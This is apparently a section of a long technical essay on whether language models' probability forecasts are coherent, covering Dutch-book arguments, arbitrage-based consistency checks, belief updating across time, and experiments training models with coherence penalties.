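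Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, chosen because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. Adding 16 questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it. Extra questions can only raise the arbitrage profit, so they also compared lists of equal length. The profit was still higher when the questions had closer logical connections, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

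Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and start from those proportions made it much less coherent. A relevant news headline also increased incoherence. So did the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a statement of optimism and from a user's admission that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 per cent. A plausible explanation is that such a remark pulls every answer in the same direction. If it raises the probabilities of both a fall and no fall, the two will add up to more than 1.

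Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced the incoherence to about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the answer was the same all five times in 95 per cent of cases. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently produce coherent forecasts when the prompt showed which answers had to fit together, but it didn't do so reliably when given one question at a time, which is how most users would ask.

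### Earlier checks on forecasts

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers nobody can yet verify, and found that GPT-4 gave conflicting probabilities to claims and their negations. They mostly measured conflicts by simple differences, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation counted as just as inconsistent as 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums miss 1 by 0.10.

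*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market whose prices move as people trade. Its formula gives about 0.01 for answers of 0.50 and 0.60, but 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, because it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The paper counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the rain pair, which scores 0.003, would pass.

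"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tested forecasters on ten rules, covering negation, rewording, "and", "or" and conditional probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting platforms. These checks test whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Across forecasters, overall violation scores correlated with Brier scores, which measure error, at 0.62 on those questions and 0.49 on questions from news articles, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlations varied greatly by rule. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. For negation they were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that did better on negation tended to be less accurate on the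 news questions. Passing the negation checks is therefore weak evidence of a good forecaster.

### Tests of newer models

Recent models rarely make the most famous mistake, which is to rate "A and B" more probable than A. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never made it in English, and the worst made it on 10 per cent of items. All five did much worse on questions where a probability should rise or fall steadily with a dose, getting the direction wrong in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. But such a reversal exposes a model to a Dutch book only if one claim logically implies the other, and is otherwise a mistake about the world.

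Measured incoherence also depends on how researchers extract a probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation were from summing to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.293 when researchers read the probability from the first token of its answer and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. Jev, a model that supplies probabilities directly with its decisions, had a gap of 0.064, but the sum of its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options exceeded 1 by 0.14.

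*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder rule that involves a hidden fact. In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close, and the model can only infer from the newspaper's record whether it is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the one implied by its other answers.

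The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Potash reports most results in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.50. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged 0.37 in log-odds. All seven models had small average gaps on simple items that supplied every number. The largest gaps came when a claim had several parts and the evidence used words such as "usually".

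Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate chance variation from lasting conflicts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would remove much of the incoherence. Gemini's conflicts tended to persist, although the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when one wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

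### Which answers belong to one reasoner?

Most of these tests combine answers from separate sessions, which assumes that they come from a single reasoner. If one person puts the probability of rain at 0.70 and another puts the probability of no rain at 0.35, they disagree, but neither is incoherent.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. A model that writes first as a cautious doctor and then as a drug salesman need not give the same probability that a drug works. Probabilities can also differ without being incoherent when the prompts contain different information. If only one prompt mentions dark clouds, the two probabilities of rain should differ.

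But models also give different answers when only the style of the question changes. Dragonevskiy shows how this can result from learning to predict text. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80 per cent of those who write formally assert it, against 20 per cent of those who write casually. A model that has learned this perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after a casual one. Both answers are correct predictions about the text. But if the model bets at these odds, a bettor can buy a bet on the claim from it for 0.20 and sell it back for 0.80, gaining 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that answers in a single format were close to coherent, but bets on negations and across formats could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15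 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy argues that a model's answers should agree across any formats the people deploying it treat as equivalent, because a user's choice of format is no evidence about whether a claim is true. This seems right for a model that people consult about facts, but it would be wrong for one built to imitate different authors.

Some of the remarks that Andrews and Sarkar added to their prompts might count as evidence, since a user who feels optimistic about a company may know something about it. Because all 14 questions about a stock included the same remark, it could justify forecasts that differ from those in the main test, but not forecasts that conflict with one another.

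Chance variation is harder to classify. Suppose that over many sessions a model's answers average 0.68 for rain and 0.32 for no rain, but a user happens to get 0.70 and 0.35. The averages are coherent, and they are probably better evidence of what the model believes, if it believes anything. But the user still has to act on 0.70 and 0.35. A company that combines answers from hundreds of sessions into one plan is treating them as a single reasoner's beliefs, and any conflicts between them will end up in the plan whether or not we blame the model.

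### What the tests miss

A model can be perfectly coherent and still far too confident. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would have an arbitrage profit of zero on any list of events. Dragonevskiy found a 7-billion-parameter model whose incoherence was close to zero while its confidence was close to the maximum on most items. A forecaster who answered 0.50 to everything would pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks but would do badly on Andrews and Sarkar's test, because four ranges at 0.50 each add up to 2, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.25.

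These measures can't detect violations of strict coherence either. The imaginary model's credence of zero in an earthquake in Paris exposes it to a possible loss but not a guaranteed one, so the arbitrage profit is zero. Measuring the distance to the nearest strictly coherent credences wouldn't help, because those can be as close to 0 as we like. An examiner testing for strict coherence has to look for zeros directly, including those that the model's other answers imply.

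To calculate the arbitrage profit, we need to know which combinations of claims can be true together. This is easy for claims about which range a share price falls in. For a mathematical claim, if we allow only combinations that are mathematically possible, we need to know whether the claim is true, and the profit then just measures the model's error. Potash's items that supply every number come closest to this case, since the right answer can be calculated from those numbers.

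We could still test whether a model's mathematical beliefs are coherent without knowing which are true. For example, an examiner could ask for the probability of each value of the 10^100th digit of pi, and separately for the probability that the digit is even. The ten probabilities should add up to 1, and those for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 should add up to the probability of "even". A model that gave 0.10 to each value and 0.50 to "even" would pass, although a bettor who knew the digit could guarantee a profit of 0.90 per unit of stake against it. The tests by Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues, and Potash contain no questions of this kind, so we can learn little from them about how well a model handles logical uncertainty.

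### Does coherence make forecasts more accurate?

Incoherence helps to identify wrong answers. Larger gaps went with larger errors in each of Potash's seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. In one case, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735 as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. Its other answers implied the correct figure, 0.605, so an examiner could have spotted the conflict without knowing the answer. The model had given the rate among batteries that people had in fact charged slowly, most of which came from a better production line.

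Part of this relationship is automatic, as Potash notes. If two ways of deriving the same probability give very different results, at least one result must be far from the truth. A small gap is less informative, because both results can be wrong in the same way. Even the coherent answers had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 0.50. We also can't tell from a large gap which answer to trust. The answer implied by a model's other probabilities was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of the highly incoherent cases for Gemini, but in only 28 per cent for Haiku.

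None of this shows that coherence causes accuracy. A more capable model may be better at both, and a hard question may produce both inconsistencies and mistakes. Andrews also cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. This suggests that improving a model's forecasting can also make it more coherent.

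We can calculate how much accuracy coherence guarantees. If a model's 14 forecasts have an arbitrage profit of 0.199, replacing them with the nearest coherent ones, by squared distance, must lower the average Brier score by between 0.003 and 0.040. The best and worst of Andrews and Sarkar's models differed by 0.019 in Brier score, so incoherence could explain a little of that difference or all of it. At GPT-OSS-120B's typical profit of 0.002, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004, which is negligible.

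To make forecasts more coherent, Paleka and colleagues used a program that took a question, generated related ones, got GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for all of them, and adjusted those forecasts to remove the conflicts. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem that coherent forecasts can always do better, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score across the whole group of questions. If it rains, moving the rain pair to the nearest coherent pair improves the score for "no rain" but worsens the score for "rain", so someone who asked only about rain would have done better with the original forecast.

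An experiment that changed a model's coherence but not its information would give better evidence. Asking all 14 share-price questions together almost does this, and we could compare the Brier scores with those from separate sessions. The model might also improve because it reasons for longer, so one control should have it answer 14 unrelated questions together, with the same amount of reasoning. A second control should average several answers to the same question, because reducing chance variation can improve accuracy without resolving any lasting conflict. If the forecasts for related questions beat both controls by more than the theorem guarantees, and improved most where the original conflicts were largest, we would have good evidence that making the answers fit together had helped the model find better ones.

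## Must present beliefs match expected later beliefs?

Most of the conflicts so far are between answers a model gives on the same information. Beliefs can also conflict across time, as the superconditioning example showed, when a reasoner's current credence differs from the credence it expects to have, on average, after learning more.

### A Dutch book on two dates

Suppose that this morning our imaginary model has a credence of 0.70 in rain tomorrow. Tonight it will read a barometer, and it gives the barometer a 0.50 chance of falling. It plans to raise its credence to 0.90 if the barometer falls and lower it to 0.30 if it doesn't. These average 0.60, so the model expects its credence tonight to be 0.10 lower than it is now.

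A bettor who knows the plan needs three trades, all at the model's prices. This morning the bettor sells the model a bet on rain and buys from it a contract that pays whatever the model's price for the rain bet is tonight. The model's price for that contract is 0.60. Tonight the bettor buys the rain bet back.

| The model's gains and losses | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
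| Buys the rain bet this morning | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Sells the contract this morning | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Pays out on the contract tonight | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Sells the rain bet tonight | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| **Total** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** |

The model no longer holds a bet on rain, so tomorrow's weather makes no difference.

The philosopher David Lewis devised the first argument of this kind, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Lewis proved that conditioning is the only plan for learning that avoids such losses, provided the reasoner will become certain of one of finitely many possible observations. Applying the same test to other claims shows why. Suppose the model lowers this morning's credence in rain to 0.60, which matches the average, and has a credence of 0.40 in "the barometer will fall and it will rain." Tonight that second credence will be either 0.90 or 0, which averages 0.45,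 so the bettor can still win. This morning's credence matches the average only if the model plans to move to 0.80 when the barometer falls, which is what conditioning requires (0.40/0.50 = 0.80).

Patrick Maher objected that the model could foresee the loss and refuse to trade this morning. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that refusing doesn't help. In our example, the bettor can still buy a bet on rain from the model tonight, for 0.90 or 0.30. The model expects to receive 0.60 on average for a bet it now values at 0.70, so by its present credences it expects to lose 0.10 whether or not it trades this morning.

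The argument is about plans for revising beliefs, and a change of mind doesn't show that the plan behind it was bad. Mahtani describes someone whose credence that a cricket match will be cancelled rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when storm clouds gather. A bettor could have profited by buying a bet on cancellation from this person at the lower price and selling it back at the higher one, but only by knowing about the clouds in advance. The bettor is therefore allowed to see a person's credences only as they change.

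### Delia's kebabs

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen extended Lewis's argument to every foreseeable change of credence, whatever its cause. His Reflection principle requires your current credence in a claim to be 0.90 on the supposition that your later credence in it will be 0.90.

Mahtani's example of someone who breaks this rule is Delia, whose credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.70 at the start of the evening. She thinks there is a 0.20 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and irrationally confident, with a credence of 0.90. Supposing that this happens doesn't make her think any better of kebabs now, so her credence on that supposition is still 0.70. A bookie offers her three bets:

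- Early in the evening, she pays £0.04 for a bet that returns £0.20 if her 10pm credence is 0.90.
- At the same time, she receives £0.70 and promises to pay £1 if kebabs are healthy. The bookie cancels this bet if her 10pm credence isn't 0.90.
- At 10pm, if her credence is 0.90, she pays £0.90 for a bet that returns £1 if kebabs are healthy.

| What happens | Bet on her credence | Early kebab bet | 10pm kebab bet | Total |
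|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence doesn't reach 0.90 | −£0.04 | – | – | −£0.04 |
| It does, and kebabs are healthy | +£0.16 | −£0.30 | +£0.10 | −£0.04 |
| It does, and kebabs are unhealthy | +£0.16 | +£0.70 | −£0.90 | −£0.04 |

Delia is certain to lose, but her early beliefs seem sensible. Reflection would require her to defer to her own drunken opinion as if it were an expert's.

Most philosophers think the argument for Reflection is flawed, and several have tried to reject it while keeping Lewis's argument. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that don't. Mahtani's test for incoherence is whether the bets lose under every interpretation of the non-logical words. The bets against Delia don't, because if "credence" meant half-credence, the early kebab bet would be off while the 10pm bet was on, and she could finish £0.06 ahead. Fred, a science student who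 plans to overreact to an experiment, still counts as incoherent. He will move to 0.90 if the experiment succeeds, when he should move to 0.70, and the bets against him don't mention his credences.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla objects that people bet on claims with fixed meanings, so reinterpreting the words is irrelevant. His own explanation is that the bookie must know Delia's 10pm credence infallibly. A bookie who wrongly thought it had stayed at 0.70 wouldn't offer the last bet, and Delia would be £0.86 ahead if kebabs were unhealthy. Rescorla shows that without infallible bookies, someone who breaks Reflection but plans to condition is safe from sure loss, while someone who plans to do anything else is not.

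This is a good defence of Delia but a weaker one for software, because a bettor is unlikely to misread a price that a language model prints. A better reason to excuse Delia is that her 10pm credence will be the mistaken one, and changing her earlier credence to match would only spread the mistake. Skyrms makes a similar concession about Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail closer. Ulysses shouldn't adopt that belief now just to make his beliefs match, because rationality doesn't require coherence "at all costs".

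Forgetting is another awkward case. Mahtani imagines someone who is certain of eating meatballs tonight but a year later has a credence of only 0.10 in having done so. The drop in credence isn't irrational, even though it doesn't come from conditioning. Similarly, a language model that loses the start of a long conversation can become less certain of what was said there without being irrational.

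### How large is the mismatch?

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) makes this demand measurable. It considers a model together with its rule for updating. The model predicts what data it will see next. For each possibility, it updates and makes a new prediction about some target, such as tomorrow's weather. The model is predictively coherent for that target and that update if its present prediction equals the average of its new predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is.

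Let D be the total variation distance between the present prediction and the expected later one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. In the barometer example, D is 0.10. Reason and colleagues prove that if the reasoner must always be able to cover everything it might owe, a bettor's guaranteed winnings are at most D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's starting wealth.

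The bettor can force a sure loss of D/(1 + D), about 0.09 for our model, on a reasoner that starts with 1. If the reasoner makes the three trades at stake s, it has 1 − sD left after the first two and might owe s, so s can't exceed 1/(1 + D). The sure loss is sD, which is D/(1 + D) at the largest stake. No other bets can force a larger one. The later trades are fair by the reasoner's own expectations, so a sure loss L has to come from valuing the earlier bets in two ways. Those values differ by at most D times the range of the bets' payoffs, and the rule about covering debts limits that range to 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which gives the same limit.

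D alone doesn't show whether a model is learning badly or hardly learning at all. Reason and colleagues therefore also calculate an incoherence ratio, which is the squared distance between the present and expected later predictions, divided by the average squared distance of the later predictions from their average. For our model this is 0.10²/0.30², or about 0.11. If its prediction were certain to drop to 0.60 whatever the barometer showed, D would still be 0.10, but the ratio would be infinite because the whole change would be predictable.

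They tested many statistical and machine-learning models, including Gaussian processes, decision trees, nearest neighbours, approximate Bayesian neural networks and TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, but no language models. Models that condition exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero. The median ratio was below 0.01 for a simple logistic regression and 0.71 for BART, a tree method with a Bayesian design. TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets, but on all five classification datasets its ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate, nearly coherent model.

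A mismatch between a model's present beliefs and its expected later beliefs can affect which data it collects. One common method picks the experiment expected to leave the model least uncertain. Another picks the experiment with the largest expected drop in uncertainty, measured from the average later prediction instead of the present one. The two methods pick the same experiment if the model is coherent, because its average later prediction is the same for every experiment. If the model is incoherent, that average can vary between experiments, so the methods can pick different ones. Across 1,000 simulated problems, they did so in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models used them.

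The loss from a disagreement did not correlate with the incoherence ratio and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two models were about equally incoherent, but one lost almost nine times as much from disagreements as the other. In a simpler experiment, though, the first method led an incoherent model to collect worse data than random choice would have, while the second brought the same model close to the exact Bayesian result. For an AI system that chooses its own experiments, this result is a better reason to care about the mismatch than the risk of meeting Lewis's bettor. So far, the evidence covers only data choices that look one update ahead.

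### Do language models update this way?

A sequence of predictions is a martingale if the expected next prediction always equals the present one. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 data such as the results of 50 flips of a biased coin, then had the models generate more flips. Generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change a model's prediction. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, but failures were more common at 100. Falck and colleagues call such changes in prediction "introspective hallucinations", because they result from the model querying itself.

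Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answered the same question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. In the example the paper plots, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction.

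The beliefs a model settles on needn't be more accurate than its first ones. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but 50 per cent of the time when Kim and colleagues used its long-run answers. The instruction to keep answering may be partly responsible, since accuracy returned to 78 per cent when the model was first shown five of its ordinary answers. Still, a model that had adjusted its first answer to match its expected later ones would have been less accurate.

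Neither test involves reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as they reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model judged how strongly each step supported a claim. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its earlier belief. It should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores.

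He and colleagues call this entrenchment, but a positive slope can also arise because a model's early credences were too cautious. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to ten claims, nine of them true, and 0.20 to ten others, one of them true. It then works out every answer correctly. Its average credence rises by 0.10 in the first group and falls by 0.10 in the second, which gives a slope of 0.33, although every change was towards the truth. The link with worse forecasts makes this explanation less likely for the models He and colleagues tested, but we can't rule it out from the slope alone.

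Measurement noise pushes the slope the other way, because a belief measured too high by chance will usually seem to fall at the next measurement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents that run experiments, corrects for this. It also uses a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If beliefs form a martingale, the sum of their squared changes should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a credence p. If a credence went from 0.50 to 0.90 and back, its squared changes would sum to 0.32, but uncertainty would not have fallen. One such path would not show that the agent was overreacting, but many would suggest it.

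A coherent reasoner's confidence can grow during reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's probability for the answer it eventually chose rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. A perfectly coherent reasoner's probability would usually rise too, because we choose which answer to track only after seeing where the reasoning ended. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking is about whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence afterwards is about one particular answer. A rise from 0.70 to 0.95 on one problem therefore doesn't show that a model is incoherent. But if it starts at 0.70 on many similar problems, its confidence after thinking should average about 0.70 across them.

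### Changing your mind only by thinking

Reading a barometer gives the model new information, while a calculation only works out what follows from information the model already has. The requirement that present beliefs match expected later beliefs can therefore mean several things. The model's probability of 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime" illustrates how much these meanings differ.

We could prompt the model to predict what it will conclude. If it outputs a 0.60 chance of finding that the number is prime and a 0.40 chance of finding that it isn't, its expected later credence is 0.60, which matches its present credence, so it passes. This test is too lenient, because a model that cannot predict how its credences will drift can pass by always predicting no change.

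We could also run the model's reasoning a hundred times and average its later credences. If it does the division correctly every time, the average is 0 and D is 0.60. To pass, the model would need the right credence before doing the calculation. That would require logical omniscience about everything it can work out.

A more reasonable version groups together questions that the model can't yet tell apart. Of the numbers that the model gives a 0.60 probability of being prime before dividing, about 60 per cent should be prime. If only 30 per cent are, a simple program could sell the model bets at 0.60, buy them back after the division for 0.30 on average, and keep profiting without any information about a particular number. Logical induction protects against this kind of betting strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices come to match what it expects its later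 prices to be, even when it learns only by computing for longer.

Exact Reflection is too strong even for a logical inductor. Consider the sentence "My price for this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.50". If tomorrow's price is exactly 0.50, the sentence is false, so today's credence conditional on that price should be 0, but Reflection requires 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a weaker form of self-trust, in which the reasoner knows its later price only to limited precision.

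Even the grouped version doesn't show which belief to correct. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that settles on a hypothesis at the start and then produces text that supports it. Its confidence grows with the length of the reasoning, but its accuracy stays the same. Suppose such a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and gives a confidence of 0.70 after brief reasoning and 0.85 after long reasoning. It could make the two match by giving 0.85 from the start, but it would then be overconfident at both points. It should instead discount its later confidence, as Delia does.

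Whether a model's present credences should match those it expects to hold after further thinking alone depends on whether the later credences are better, which we can test. We would record a model's credences before and after long reasoning on many questions with known answers, giving it no new information in between. On half the questions, we would fit a simple rule that predicts the later credence from the early one and the type of question. On the other half, we would replace each early credence with the rule's prediction and check whether the Brier score improves.

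If the predicted credences scored better than the early ones, the model would have failed to use easily available information about its own reasoning, and we could fairly require its early credences to match its predictions. We should also compare the predicted credences with early credences corrected using the true answers. If the two did about equally well, we could use later credences as a substitute for answers on similar questions that nobody can check yet. If the predicted credences scored worse than the early ones, the model would be in Delia's position, and should rely on its early credence or spend less time thinking.

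## Does training for coherence make better reasoners?

A developer who finds incoherence in a model could try to train it away by adjusting the model's weights to reduce a penalty for incoherence. The penalty would be easy to apply, because a computer can find a Dutch book without waiting for any outcomes. But it is only worth using if it improves the model's beliefs.

### A penalty that needs no correct answers

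Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as the penalty. A program would generate a set of related events, prompt the model for the probability of each, and calculate the profit. The program determines which events can happen together when it generates them, and nobody needs to know which ones did happen. It could also describe the same event in several ways, so that the penalty would include conflicts between wordings. Andrews and Sarkar, who found that coherence and accuracy tended to go together across 15 models, also suggest rewarding models this way for whole sets of answers.

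This penalty is more thorough than a list of separate checks. By de Finetti's theorem, if the profit is zero, the same answers would pass any further test of coherence.

The penalty for the rain pair would be 0.025. Lowering either answer reduces the penalty equally fast, so training that adjusted only these two numbers would move them to 0.675 and 0.325, whatever the weather. Answers of 0.01 and 0.99 would get no penalty. Answers of 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime" and 0.40 for its negation would also get none, unless the list of worlds already reflected the fact that 641 divides 2^32 + 1. The dogmatic reasoner that believes whatever is true in one arbitrary world would never get a penalty for claims in propositional logic.

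Andrews proposes similar penalties for when a model's choices don't fit any fixed goal. A model that incurred no penalties would act on well-defined beliefs and goals, but Andrews warns that these "could both be terrible". He therefore wants the penalties to supplement other training. He reports no training experiment of his own.

### Two authors who disagree

Language models first learn to predict text, and Dragonevskiy proves that doing this perfectly can make a model incoherent. In the earlier example, a model gave the same claim a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after a casual one, because that was how often each kind of writer asserted it.

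The general version has two authors who write equally often. The first always asserts the claim and writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The second always denies it and writes formally with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Half of all texts are formal, and the first author wrote (1 + ρ)/2 of those. The best predictions are therefore (1 + ρ)/2 after a formal question and (1 − ρ)/2 after a casual one, and the bettor is guaranteed to gain the difference, ρ. Each author is consistent, and the model's answers within each style are coherent.

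Ordinary training would also undo any repair. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that appeared. With ρ = 0.6, as in the example, a model that adapts to the style has an average penalty of about 0.500 for predicting whether a text asserts the claim. A model that gives the same probability in both styles has an average penalty of at least 0.693. A larger model with more data would only get closer to the conflicting predictions. Dragonevskiy concludes that developers need an additional penalty that compares answers across wordings.

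One objection is that style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy accepts this and says that the model has made no mistake in predicting text, but a user who types casually is not one of the two authors. If formal writers are better informed, style is also evidence about the truth. But then the evidence is that most formal writers assert the claim, and the model has that evidence however the user phrases the question, so it should give the claim a high probability both times.

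The theorem is only about predicting text. Developers then train their models to answer questions, which could shrink or widen the gap, so we have to measure it in practice.

### Betting against a model while it trains

Dragonevskiy tested four models already trained to follow instructions: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The 600 groups of related claims covered real things, such as capitals and rivers, and invented ones. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if every model's median profit was below 0.05, and the highest was 0.024.

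A second analysis of the same data found larger conflicts between formats. The profit of 0.15 mentioned earlier is the smallest Qwen model's average when it judged each claim once as a yes-or-no question in Russian and once as a true-or-false question in English. The averages were 0.02 for the middle model and 0.06 for the largest. The two-author theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, but Dragonevskiy notes that finding it after the fact does not test the theorem.

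The training experiments used the smallest Qwen model. Some runs trained it only on factual questions with known answers. Others added a penalty equal to the profit the best possible bettor could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. A later experiment added a calibration term, the Brier score on those same claims where the truth is known.

| Training | Median profit, claim and negation | Average profit across formats | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of inference |
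|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.10 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only (10 runs) | 0.282 | 0.12 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and betting penalty (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.04 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, betting penalty and calibration term (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.04 | 85% | 91% |

The betting penalty nearly eliminated conflicts between claims and their negations, but two of the first four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every answer moved to 0.50. In the other, the answers became extreme and consistent with one another but no longer corresponded to the truth.

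The accuracy theorem doesn't rule this out. It guarantees an improvement only for a move to the nearest coherent answers, and training can produce coherent answers that are much further away. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to a true claim and 0.20 to its negation, for a total score of 0.05. Moving to the nearest coherent answers, 0.85 and 0.15, lowers the total to 0.045. Moving to 0.50 and 0.50 also removes the betting penalty, but raises the total to 0.50.

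With the calibration term, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The term was probably the main reason, but this experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best validation score, which partly measured accuracy. That selection alone would have discarded some collapsed versions. The calibration term also requires correct answers, so it loses some of the savings of a penalty that doesn't need them.

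To separate the effects, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the calibration term but no betting penalty. The profit across formats was 0.14, no better than after training on facts alone, so the improvement across formats came from the betting penalty. For claims and negations, the calibration term by itself reduced the median from 0.282 to 0.118.

None of this shows that coherence made the model a better judge of facts. The difference between 83 and 85 per cent is smaller than the usual variation between runs, which is about three percentage points. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved from 78 to 82 per cent, but the calibration term had given it extra correct answers. To tell whether coherence helped, we would need to compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the calibration term alone, and Dragonevskiy makes that comparison only for incoherence.

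Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones takes less compute than training it. On pairs of claims and negations, this raised the original model's accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, but on pairs of rewordings it lowered accuracy from 50 to 47 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about Brier scores rather than accuracy. If a model gives a true claim 0.70 in one wording and 0.20 in another, moving both to 0.45 improves the total Brier score from 0.73 to 0.605. But both answers are then below 0.50, so the model gets both wrong instead of one.

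All these bets relied on knowing how the claims were related. If nobody has listed the connections in a text, the bettor would have to find them. Dragonevskiy took a small step towards this by having a network choose among eight unlabelled sets of bets, four genuine and four fake. The network learned to put 75 per cent of its budget on the genuine ones.

### Coherent because it is certain

The 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of only 0.0001 before any of this training. That may not show an advantage of larger models, because this model, as mentioned earlier, was close to certain about most items. For every type of question, at least nine in ten of its answers were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05.

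A model this certain can easily get a low median. When every answer is close to 0 or 1, a claim and its negation either fit together almost perfectly or conflict almost completely, so the median is near zero if most pairs fit. The other conflicts can still be severe. Across formats, about 13 per cent of claims allowed a bettor a profit above 0.25, where the maximum for such a pair is 0.50.

SmolLM3 was confident about real things but much less confident about invented ones, as a well-informed model should be. The Qwen models' extreme certainty may therefore come from their training and not from size alone.

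### Training on outcomes instead

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast events, using about 52,000 questions that other AI models had written from news articles. The reward depended on whether each answer was right and how well calibrated the model's confidence was, and nothing in the training compared one answer with another.

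They then gave the model the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions about events up to 2028. The average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026, an improvement of about 15 per cent. The 44 per cent improvement reported in the paper's main text doesn't match its detailed results. Violations of the rule for "and" fell by 75 per cent, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46 per cent. Negation violations may have risen because most of the training questions asked for a name or a place and only about 2,000 had yes-or-no answers, so the model had little practice at judging a claim and its opposite.

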